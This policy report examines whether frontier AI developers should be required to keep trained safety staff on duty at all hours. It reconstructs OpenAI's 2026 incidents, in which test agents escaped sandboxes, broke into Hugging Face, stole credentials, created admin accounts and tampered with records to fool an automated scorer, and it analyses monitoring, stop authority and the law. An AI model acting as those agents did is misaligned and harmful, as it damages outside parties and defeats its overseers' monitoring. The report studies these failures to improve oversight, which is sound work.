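# Requiring trained safety staff around the clock at AI developers

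## What a continuous staffing rule is

A continuous staffing rule legally requires a company to keep qualified people available day and night to deal with danger. Such rules are familiar from nuclear power plants and hospitals. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rule would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each would need continuous cover, meaning that a qualified person can act on a safety alert at any time.

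No AI law in force appears to impose such a rule. The closest laws, in the European Union and California, concern safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out how it finds and limits severe risks. Companies do not typically promise round-the-clock staffing in these frameworks either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine recurring elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. None of the nine concerns how many people are on duty, or when. A company may still have staff on duty overnight without saying so publicly.

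### What safety staff do

Safety work continues throughout a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into research, when the company trains and tests the model in sealed computing environments (sandboxes); internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when customers get access to it. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

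The best-known part of the job is testing. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, from late 2024, describes Newton Cheng of Anthropic starting a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. He then read what one of them did. His team ran thousands of safety tests that October to learn how good the model was at dangerous things before the company decided whether to release it.

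While a model trains, and later while employees use it, monitoring software checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get round a safeguard. People could not read all of this material, so they take over when the software raises an alert. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can run code or operate other software.

The duty responder is the person who receives an alert first and decides what to do about it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that when its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alarm is real.

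Finally, staff reconstruct what the model did and report it to management, the outsiders it affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities. OpenAI also publishes some cases voluntarily. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months ("misalignment" is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended). Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told Politico that reporting times must fall dramatically and that both governments and laboratories need real-time data, according to Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian account of the interviews.

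### Why the hours matter

Much of this work can wait until morning, such as a test report due before a release in three weeks. The case for night cover rests on the smaller part that cannot wait. That part has grown because large training runs continue through nights and weekends for weeks or months, and AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own, also run outside working hours.

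In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. That period began on a Saturday, so a team that worked Monday to Friday would have returned after the intrusion was finished. OpenAI later advised other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack will be slowed by the limits of human attention and coordination.

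The breach also came out of a test, so a rule that covered only released products would have missed it. Such tests are meant to reveal danger before it reaches anyone, and developers switch off some safeguards during them to measure a model's full capabilities.

Compared with those 13 hours, OpenAI's targets and design limits allow about an hour from the first sign of a concern to a halt, provided that someone answers the page. The company aims to send a notice within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern, and allows responders another 30 to rule out a false alarm. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system introduced by OpenAI in November 2026 that cuts off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. An actual incident can go better or worse than these targets. In September 2026, when another OpenAI model found a way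 onto the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

People spend nearly all of that hour noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Better switches will not shorten it much further, and if nobody answers the page until Monday, the 35 seconds matter very little.

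### Presence, competence and authority

A staffing rule can require that someone be available when an alert arrives, that this person be trained to understand it, and that they have the authority to stop the work. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a test or a deployment without asking permission first.

Suppose a law requires only that someone be present. A developer could comply by hiring a night clerk to watch the alert desk. At three on a Sunday morning, the clerk sees that a model under test is sending files to an outside address. He cannot tell whether this is part of the test, so he phones a researcher, who happens to wake up. Within minutes she sees that it is not part of the test, but the run belongs to another team and she has no power to halt it. The director who has that power is on a long flight, so the files keep going out.

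If the law had required only competence, there would have been no clerk, and the researcher's certificate would have satisfied the law while she slept until morning. The director would have satisfied a law that required only authority, having the power to stop the run, but would not have heard about it until landing.

People usually take "round the clock" to mean that staff are always present, which a company can show with a rota. It is harder to tell from outside whether those staff have the authority to act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. For significant steps such as pausing development, most of the companies used phrases like "may consider"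 or "as appropriate", which a night responder could do little with. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they warn that a company's practice may differ from its written framework.

Responders with the authority to stop a job also need a technical means of doing so. Research jobs at OpenAI run on many separate pieces of code that change often, so the company built Control Room at the point where every job must request the model's output. At a company without a similar system, a responder with full permissions may still have to search for the right job to stop.

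### Two distinctions

Continuous cover comes in two forms. A staffed post has someone awake and at work at all hours. With on-call duty, a named person is off work but must answer an alert within a set time. On-call duty is far cheaper because that person can sleep through a quiet night and do an ordinary job the next day, whereas one staffed post takes several people in rotation.

On-call duty is slower than a staffed post because the person may have to wake and log in, and it also depends entirely on the alarm. If the monitoring software misses a problem, or ranks it too low to page anyone, the person on call will not be alerted. Someone at a staffed post can look at a slow trend or a medium-severity alert and become concerned. OpenAI's procedure for model behaviour relies on paging, with 24-hour paging only for the most severe alerts, so its value at night depends on how well the software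 identifies those alerts. The company was also working on a backstop that would end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. This would reduce the difference between on-call and staffed cover, but it would still depend on the alarm.

The other distinction is between safety research and safety operations. Safety research is work on better ways to make models safe, such as training methods that make a model less inclined to cheat, or measurements of how far its written reasoning can be trusted, and it produces results over months. Safety operations is the daily running of the protections a company already has, including keeping the monitors working, answering alerts, halting jobs and writing up incidents. Operations staff have to make some decisions within minutes.

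A staffing rule is about operations, but the same people often do both operations and research. OpenAI pages its researchers along with its security staff because, it says, agents can behave in new ways that fit no existing category of incident, and recognising them can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. A security engineer can recognise an intruder on a network, but perhaps only a few researchers can, for now, judge well whether a strange note that one agent left for another is a harmless quirk or the start of something worse. Being on call takes time away from their research.

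### The case for a mandate and the case against

The main argument for making continuous cover compulsory is that competition pushes companies to buy too little of it. Night cover costs money, and a responder who uses stop authority costs more, because expensive computers stand idle while a rival's keep running. Some of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. A company that alone pays for full cover therefore bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. A rule that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage. According to Mint, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a British firm that tests models for developers, said that without hard constraints, people in a race can easily persuade themselves that testing must be cut a little short.

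Stelling and colleagues found that certain companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that several measured their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Only Anthropic described in any detail a post resembling an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Governance also had the widest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the strongest governance practice among the twelve would have scored 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve because older industries offer precedents. If they are right, staffing is among the more promising things to regulate, since companies could comply without first solving an open scientific problem.

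The evidence is mixed. OpenAI set up its 24-hour paging for model behaviour although no law specifically required it. But it did so after the breach, and supporters of a mandate will answer that a rule is meant to ensure cover is in place beforehand.

Opponents can argue that a mandate would fix a job description before anyone knows which one works. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI alone revised its paging rules, extended its monitoring to more models and uses, and built a new central way to stop jobs. If a regulator had defined a night responder's duties in June, the role would have largely changed by the end of the year. Companies would then have had to fill both the old post and the new one, or argue about whether the new one counted. Automation makes this problem worse, because if software comes to halt most of the dangerous jobs before a person has read the alert, a staffing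 law may require companies to pay people who only watch.

Opponents also argue that few people can judge the behaviour of a frontier model. Pay is one sign of this scarcity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. A company that must fill a rota next month cannot train new experts in time, so it will take them from its own research teams or hire them from another organisation's. The rule would then pull people away from research that may eventually make models safe enough to need less watching. The strength of this objection depends on whether a duty responder has to be a researcher, which nobody has yet established. A good engineer might be able to learn the work in a few months and call a researcher only for the hard cases.

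## What on-call staff did in OpenAI's 2026 incidents

The July breach of Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented case of people at a frontier developer receiving warnings about a model and deciding what to do. Such a response can fail because no alert arrives, nobody is available to read the alert, the person who reads it misjudges it, or nobody is sure who may stop the work. Requiring staff to be present at all hours addresses only the problem of nobody being available, so the rule's value depends largely on how often that was the cause.

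Nearly everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for an independent study, but only of July 7 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period leaves out what staff decided on June 27, July 5 and July 19.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of failure |
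|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent on an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Warning not passed on |
| Saturday June 27 | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop | Wrong judgment |
| Sunday July 5 to Tuesday July 7 | Responders found and repaired a serious compromise, and tests resumed | Wrong judgment, made without the earlier warnings |
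| July 8 to July 13 | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | No alert |
| Sunday July 19 | Responders began stopping tests five and a half hours after an alert | Unknown, possibly nobody available |
| Sunday September 20 | A person saw an alert within minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours | Unclear authority |

### The alert of June 27

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software, gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and OpenAI says they saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to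 stop the test.

A law that only required staff to be present would have changed nothing here. On-call staff received the alert on a Saturday, investigated it, and found the message board. They knew that agents were leaving each other messages and moving through a network, but they drew the wrong conclusion. The agents kept using their administrator access for another week.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning. One plausible guess is that the test misled them. ExploitGym instructs a model to attack software, so a security engineer who traces a strange scan to it may think that explains the scan. The word "advised" also suggests that the decision may have belonged to someone other than the staff, perhaps the researchers running the test.

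Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts June 27 among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have".

### The restart after July 5

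Late on July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. While restoring it the next day, the Sunday of a holiday weekend, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC (12:50 p.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters). They found an unauthorised user account and other signs of administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

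Tests resumed on July 7. A few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet.

According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents writing to one another. Others in the company had already seen the board. One team saw an agent using it in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access, and the June 27 responders also identified it. The rebuild then wiped the board as a side effect. The July 5 responders therefore repaired the weaknesses they had found, but the agents' behaviour had not changed, and they soon found other weaknesses.

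In May, staff saw the danger, but the people who later had to decide did not learn of it, so the failure is hard to blame on absent staff, poor judgment or a missing alert. Having staff on every shift does not by itself ensure that they pass on what they see. In September OpenAI announced a process through which employees can flag possible misalignment for its safety and alignment teams to investigate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*. Such a process might have brought the May observation to those teams' attention if the staff who saw the danger had thought it worth reporting.

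The restart also suggests that one better decision on June 27 might not have prevented the breach. Staff shut the service down on July 5, and testing resumed within two days. Had the on-call staff stopped the run in June, they might have patched the same flaws and restarted just as quickly. Stopping a run gives staff time to find out why the model behaved as it did, but someone has to do that work.

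### A week without an alert

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI's staff received no alert. The company had software that read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it was not running that software on these tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reports, and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

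On-call duty is useless in such a week, but a staffed post might have done better. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. No night shift could have read all the messages, though a handful of transcripts might have been enough to show a responder that something was badly wrong.

Some agents also wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party without permission. METR and Redwood found that the agents tampered with records of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. But OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, and it says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its monitors see. A person who opened the right transcript on July 11 could probably have understood it. This supports having somebody awake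 whose job includes looking through transcripts unprompted, though nobody has tested whether such a person would open the right one.

On-call staff would have had to check on the agents often, because a check each morning might have come too late. METR said that after one agent worked out how to make a Hugging Face server share files, hundreds of others were using the method within hours.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

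The alert that finally exposed the agents, for unusual use of internal accounts, came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 (5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco). Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC. OpenAI's timeline lists no staff actions between those times, during which the agents took several steps. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Shortly before 16:00 they took control of an underlying server, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

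The delay has at least three possible explanations. Perhaps nobody read the alert until people woke up. Perhaps somebody read it at once but spent hours working out that it came from ExploitGym, a link OpenAI says it made only later. Or perhaps staff understood the alert but had no quick way to halt every run. The timeline does not show when a person first opened the alert, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. This is the only episode in the table in which staff absence is a plausible cause of the delay, and someone on shift might have saved hours.

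Stopping all work with the family of models responsible took much longer. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that this work had ended, then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI didn't introduce Control Room, its central way of stopping research jobs, until November.

The dates of these incidents are no evidence that OpenAI's weekend cover was worse than its weekday cover. Four events fell on weekends, three on Saturdays (June 27, July 4 and July 11) and one on a Sunday (July 19). If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, independently of the others, the chance of all four landing on a weekend would be about 1 in 150. But they were not independent, since the same tests and often the same agents produced them. The four dates were also picked after the fact, which leaves out events that fell on weekdays. Agents first got onto the internet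 through the package service on Tuesday, May 26, and did so again on Wednesday, July 8. They found the Hugging Face credentials on a Friday. Staff also responded on two weekend days, June 27 and July 5.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI first announced its 30-minute rule on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under the rule, staff pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. The monitoring behind the rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach, can use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use.

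The important change is that, under the new rule, a grave alert stops the work unless somebody finds a reason to continue. In June, the default was to continue the test when staff were unsure.

Read strictly, the 30-minute rule would have changed the outcome on June 27 if the alert had counted as grave enough, because the agents really were scanning the network and the alarm was therefore not false. But the staff had traced the scan to a known test, and people in that position may well record a false positive and take no further action. The rule depends on whether an alarm is false, while the harder question that night was whether a true alarm mattered. A regulator who copied the rule would have to change its wording to cover this case, for instance by requiring a pause whenever a model has in fact gone outside its permitted limits. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a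 run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system to show that it works. The Tribune reported in October that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes an alert at that point would have given responders time to step in.

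These figures come from OpenAI's test of its own system. While investigating the breach, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it, so an unfamiliar incident would be a fairer test. The replay also shows only when the page would have gone out, not what the person who received it would have done. In June, staff had an alert two weeks before the breach, and the breach still happened.

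### The September 20 run

Within five weeks of that announcement, an incident tested the new arrangements. On Sunday, September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. The company did well at detecting this and having someone available, since within 18 minutes the monitors had flagged it and a person had begun to review the alert.

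The run continued for about two and a half hours after that. It was supposed to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Someone eventually stopped it manually. If the alert was of the most serious kind, as seems likely for a breach of the internet restrictions, the response exceeded the company's 30-minute limit by about two hours.

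The table puts this under unclear authority, though "unclear responsibility" may be closer. A person was there and knew about the problem. The automatic stop was meant to speed up the response, but its failure to trigger seems to have made people less sure that a stop was needed. Automation can therefore add to the duty responder's work, because they have to check whether it worked and act if it did not. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Until that is reliable, someone has to know that shutdown is their job when the automation fails.

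The incident caused little harm this time. The agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1.

When the company described its monitoring again in late October, press accounts repeated the quick detection and review, but some left out the two and a half hours. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presented the team's ability to investigate during the run as an advantage, although the run was still under way because nobody had stopped it. A staffing rule that measured only the time until a person looked at the alert would count September 20 as a success.

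### Incidents at other developers

Other companies have published less about what their staff did. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the July breach that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Straits Times also includes Google DeepMind among the developers with breaches. Neither account gives the time of an alert or mentions who was on duty.

Anthropic's staff found the company's cases by auditing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web. The same article describes a two-month campaign by OpenAI's agents on a public website, which outside researchers discovered. The Next Web concluded that automated detection had not caught a single breakout at either company. Alerts clearly do not always reach staff, but that conclusion goes a little too far, because OpenAI's alert of July 19 was automatic, even though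 it pointed to trouble on the company's own network and not at Hugging Face.

Some tests take place outside the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, began an evaluation on July 25 in which models sometimes exceeded the test's limits. It identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and informed OpenAI on August 3. A staffing requirement that applied only to developers would not have required anyone to monitor that evaluation.

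An online discussion titled *AI compromised sandbox to mine crypto without prompting on its own initiative* quotes a paper by a team that was training a model on Alibaba's cloud servers. The account is second-hand and gives no exact times. Early one morning, the team met urgently after a firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. They first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the source was the agent they were training. As at OpenAI on July 5, people responded to the alarm and began by considering familiar problems.

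## What the law requires now and who could require more

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law on frontier AI had been in force for six months and the European Union's rules for almost a year. Both applied to OpenAI, but neither sets hours for safety staff. Nor do the main provisions of the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Some of these laws include provisions on who is responsible for safety and what resources they have, and a regulator who wanted safety staff on duty at night would have to start with those provisions.

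### What the laws require of staff

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of its duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The two closest to staffing are how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and what internal governance ensures that it follows its own processes. The company decides what to write, so it could promise that an on-call engineer will answer alerts at all hours, but it could probably also comply by writing that a committee reviews incidents weekly.

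SB 53 also defines a role much like a duty responder's. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But the term only determines who gets special protection as a whistleblower, and the law does not require a company to have any covered employees. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report danger, and must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. That duty already applied in May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. But the channel is for reporting breaches of the law and specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety, so someone puzzled by a message board would have been unlikely to think of using it.

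Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the July update to its comparison of the four sets of rules, METR describes the New York law as close to California's, with faster incident reporting and a more detailed framework. METR lists no staffing duty in the New York law.

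Illinois comes a little closer to requiring round-the-clock safety staff. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's framework duty but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior personnel responsible for carrying out its safety duties, and could reasonably ask who can stop a training run at three in the morning. However, the audit leads to a report rather than an order, and the people who answer alerts at night are seldom senior. An earlier version of the bill also required each large developer to name three contacts to receive inquiries from state officials, but it set no hours for them.

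Only EU provisions oblige a developer to have enough people. The EU's AI Act covers most companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and offer it in Europe, and a Code of Practice sets out one way for them to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Under the chapter, a developer must set out how it divides responsibility for systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). According to METR, it must also give the people who oversee, manage and monitor that risk appropriate staff, money and computing power, and must staff its evaluation teams adequately.

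So a developer with nobody to monitor its models would be breaking the Code, but one with an excellent monitoring team that finishes at six might not be, because "appropriate" doesn't specify staff numbers, qualifications or working hours.

### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

Two other articles of the AI Act sound much more like a staffing mandate. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU law therefore already has words for competence and authority, two of the things a night responder needs.

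These duties apply to using high-risk systems, though, rather than training models. "High-risk" mostly describes what a system is for, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk merely by being powerful, and its developer has separate duties in another part of the Act. Article 26 binds the bank or employer that uses the high-risk system. If OpenAI used a model to screen its own job applicants in Europe, Article 26 would require a trained person to oversee the screening, but it would not require anyone to monitor the training of the model's successor.

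Even where Article 26 applies, it requires oversight only while the system is in use, so an employer that uses AI to screen applicants only on weekdays needs no overseer on Sunday. A legislator writing a staffing rule for frontier developers could borrow the article's wording on competence and authority, but would have to add the hours that staff must cover.

### Reporting deadlines

All four sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents, and the newer ones allow much less time than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the New York deadline for the most serious cases, and METR's comparison gives the EU deadlines.

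| Rules | Usual deadline | Shortest deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
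| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

A three-day deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities does not make a staffing rule unnecessary, because the three days do not begin when the incident does. If they did, a company would have to notice the incident, understand it and report it within that time, so it could not leave its alerts unread all weekend.

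In California the reporting period runs from the developer's discovery of a critical safety incident. In Illinois it runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, a 72-hour period would probably end on Thursday morning, and the 55 hours before anyone looked would not count. A competitor whose night responder recognised the same incident at once would have to report it by 2 a.m. on Tuesday, so the deadline is stricter for the company with better cover.

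A prosecutor might argue that a company knows whatever its monitoring software has recorded. The Illinois wording leaves more room for this argument than California's, since a reasonable belief requires less than a discovery. Once the Act is in force, the courts will have to decide whether a company has "learned" the facts in an alert that no employee has read.

Four days after the July breach ended, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, so a 72-hour period would not yet have begun.

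It is also doubtful that the breach was a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, the term covers theft of a model or loss of control over it if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or of over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Illinois uses the same definition, and New York's law has the same wording on deception, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents' tampering with records seems to have been aimed at an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit.

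Some of the deadlines can require weekend work after a discovery. If a company learns on Friday evening that an incident threatens lives, it must tell the authorities by Saturday evening, so it needs a manager or lawyer who can approve a disclosure at the weekend. The EU's two-day limit has the same effect. A 72-hour limit that starts on Friday evening leaves all of Monday to write the report. None of these deadlines requires anyone to monitor alerts, and reporting an incident doesn't stop it. The shortest deadline in the table is almost twice as long as the 13 hours that the agents needed at Hugging Face.

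The required contents of an incident report may matter as much as its deadline. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could provide all of that without mentioning who was on duty. The EU Code requires a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events, and a developer would find it hard to write either about the events of July 19 without explaining the five-and-a-half-hour delay.

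A legislature that wanted a deadline to make companies staff the night shift could have it run from the moment the monitoring software raises an alert, whether or not anyone has read it. A company that left an alert unread until the deadline passed would be in breach. But companies might respond by setting their monitors to raise fewer alerts, which would make everyone less safe.

### What regulators could do under existing law

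California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, but the law expressly lets it make rules only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, but neither agency can order a company to employ staff.

The Attorney General has more grounds to act, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A promise of night cover becomes binding once a company includes it in its framework. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule were part of a published framework, a delay like that of September 20 could lead to a lawsuit. But OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post, which does not make it binding under this provision.

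This gives companies a reason to keep their most specific promises out of their frameworks. They can also weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including those in blog posts, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that advertised 24-hour cover but had nobody on its rota on Sundays could break this rule even if its framework promised nothing. The rule applies only to what companies say, so it doesn't affect a company that says nothing about night cover.

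Guidance could help with that silence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces in carrying out the law. The state could publish its view that a proper account of incident response includes who answers at night. A standards body could do something similar, since a framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. A developer could still disagree with the guidance, or explain why it had not followed the standard.

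New York's regulator will have wider powers. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that these may include further reporting or publication requirements to advance the law's aims of safety and transparency. The office could probably make developers publish how many staff they have on call and how quickly those staff respond. It would have more trouble requiring developers to keep staff on call. The office could argue that such a rule advances safety, but a developer would cite the findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which give the legislature's intent as creating more transparency. Given that wording, the developer seems more likely to win.

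In Illinois, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency before it can develop or operate a frontier model there. The agency decides what the statement must contain, so it could ask companies to describe their overnight safety staffing, but it has no evident power to reject a company for a poor answer. The penalty for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day, according to METR.

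The EU's AI Office is in the strongest position to require more, having had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. The Code already calls for appropriate human resources, and the Office could interpret this to mean that a company running autonomous agents overnight needs somebody on call overnight. If an evaluation of a model raises serious concern about systemic risk, Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission, which the Office is part of, request that the developer take measures to reduce it. Those measures could include night cover at that company, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

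A developer could reply that it complies with the Act by some means other than the Code, or that good monitoring software makes night staff unnecessary. It might also object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, which would put a training run in San Francisco outside the Office's authority. METR reads the Act as covering any sufficiently large model that a company will deploy in the EU, which would include many models still in training.

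The EU could thus get some way towards a staffing duty by interpreting its existing rules. California, New York and Illinois would almost certainly need new statutes to set staffing hours and qualifications for every large developer. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could not pass its own rule in the meantime, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

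### Federal pre-emption

Even if a state passed such a statute, Congress could override it, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply where Congress pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

The White House has tried to limit the effect of state AI laws without waiting for Congress. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that seeks to do this through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it. But the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may well discourage state legislatures from passing stricter laws.

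The more serious threat to state law is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so a developer would probably have to report an agent that escaped from a test onto the internet. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits, but neither these duties nor the reporting rule would set staffing requirements.

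The bill does give the government a kind of stop authority. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or use inside the company after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would last 45 days at first. This might stop a dangerous project, but it would be far too slow for an intrusion like the one in July, and it would still depend on somebody at the company noticing the danger.

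If the FRONTIER Act passed in this form, it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California would then presumably lose its framework requirement, and with it the Attorney General's means of enforcing a developer's promise of night cover. A state law that directly required trained people to be on duty might survive, since staffing is not one of the three subjects. Developers could more easily challenge a law that only made them publish a staffing plan, because that looks like transparency.

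Congress had not settled the matter by the autumn. On September 9 OpenAI was still urging it to act before it adjourned. On November 10 Ziosi and her co-authors described the federal government as still grappling with how to regulate frontier AI.

### Other proposals

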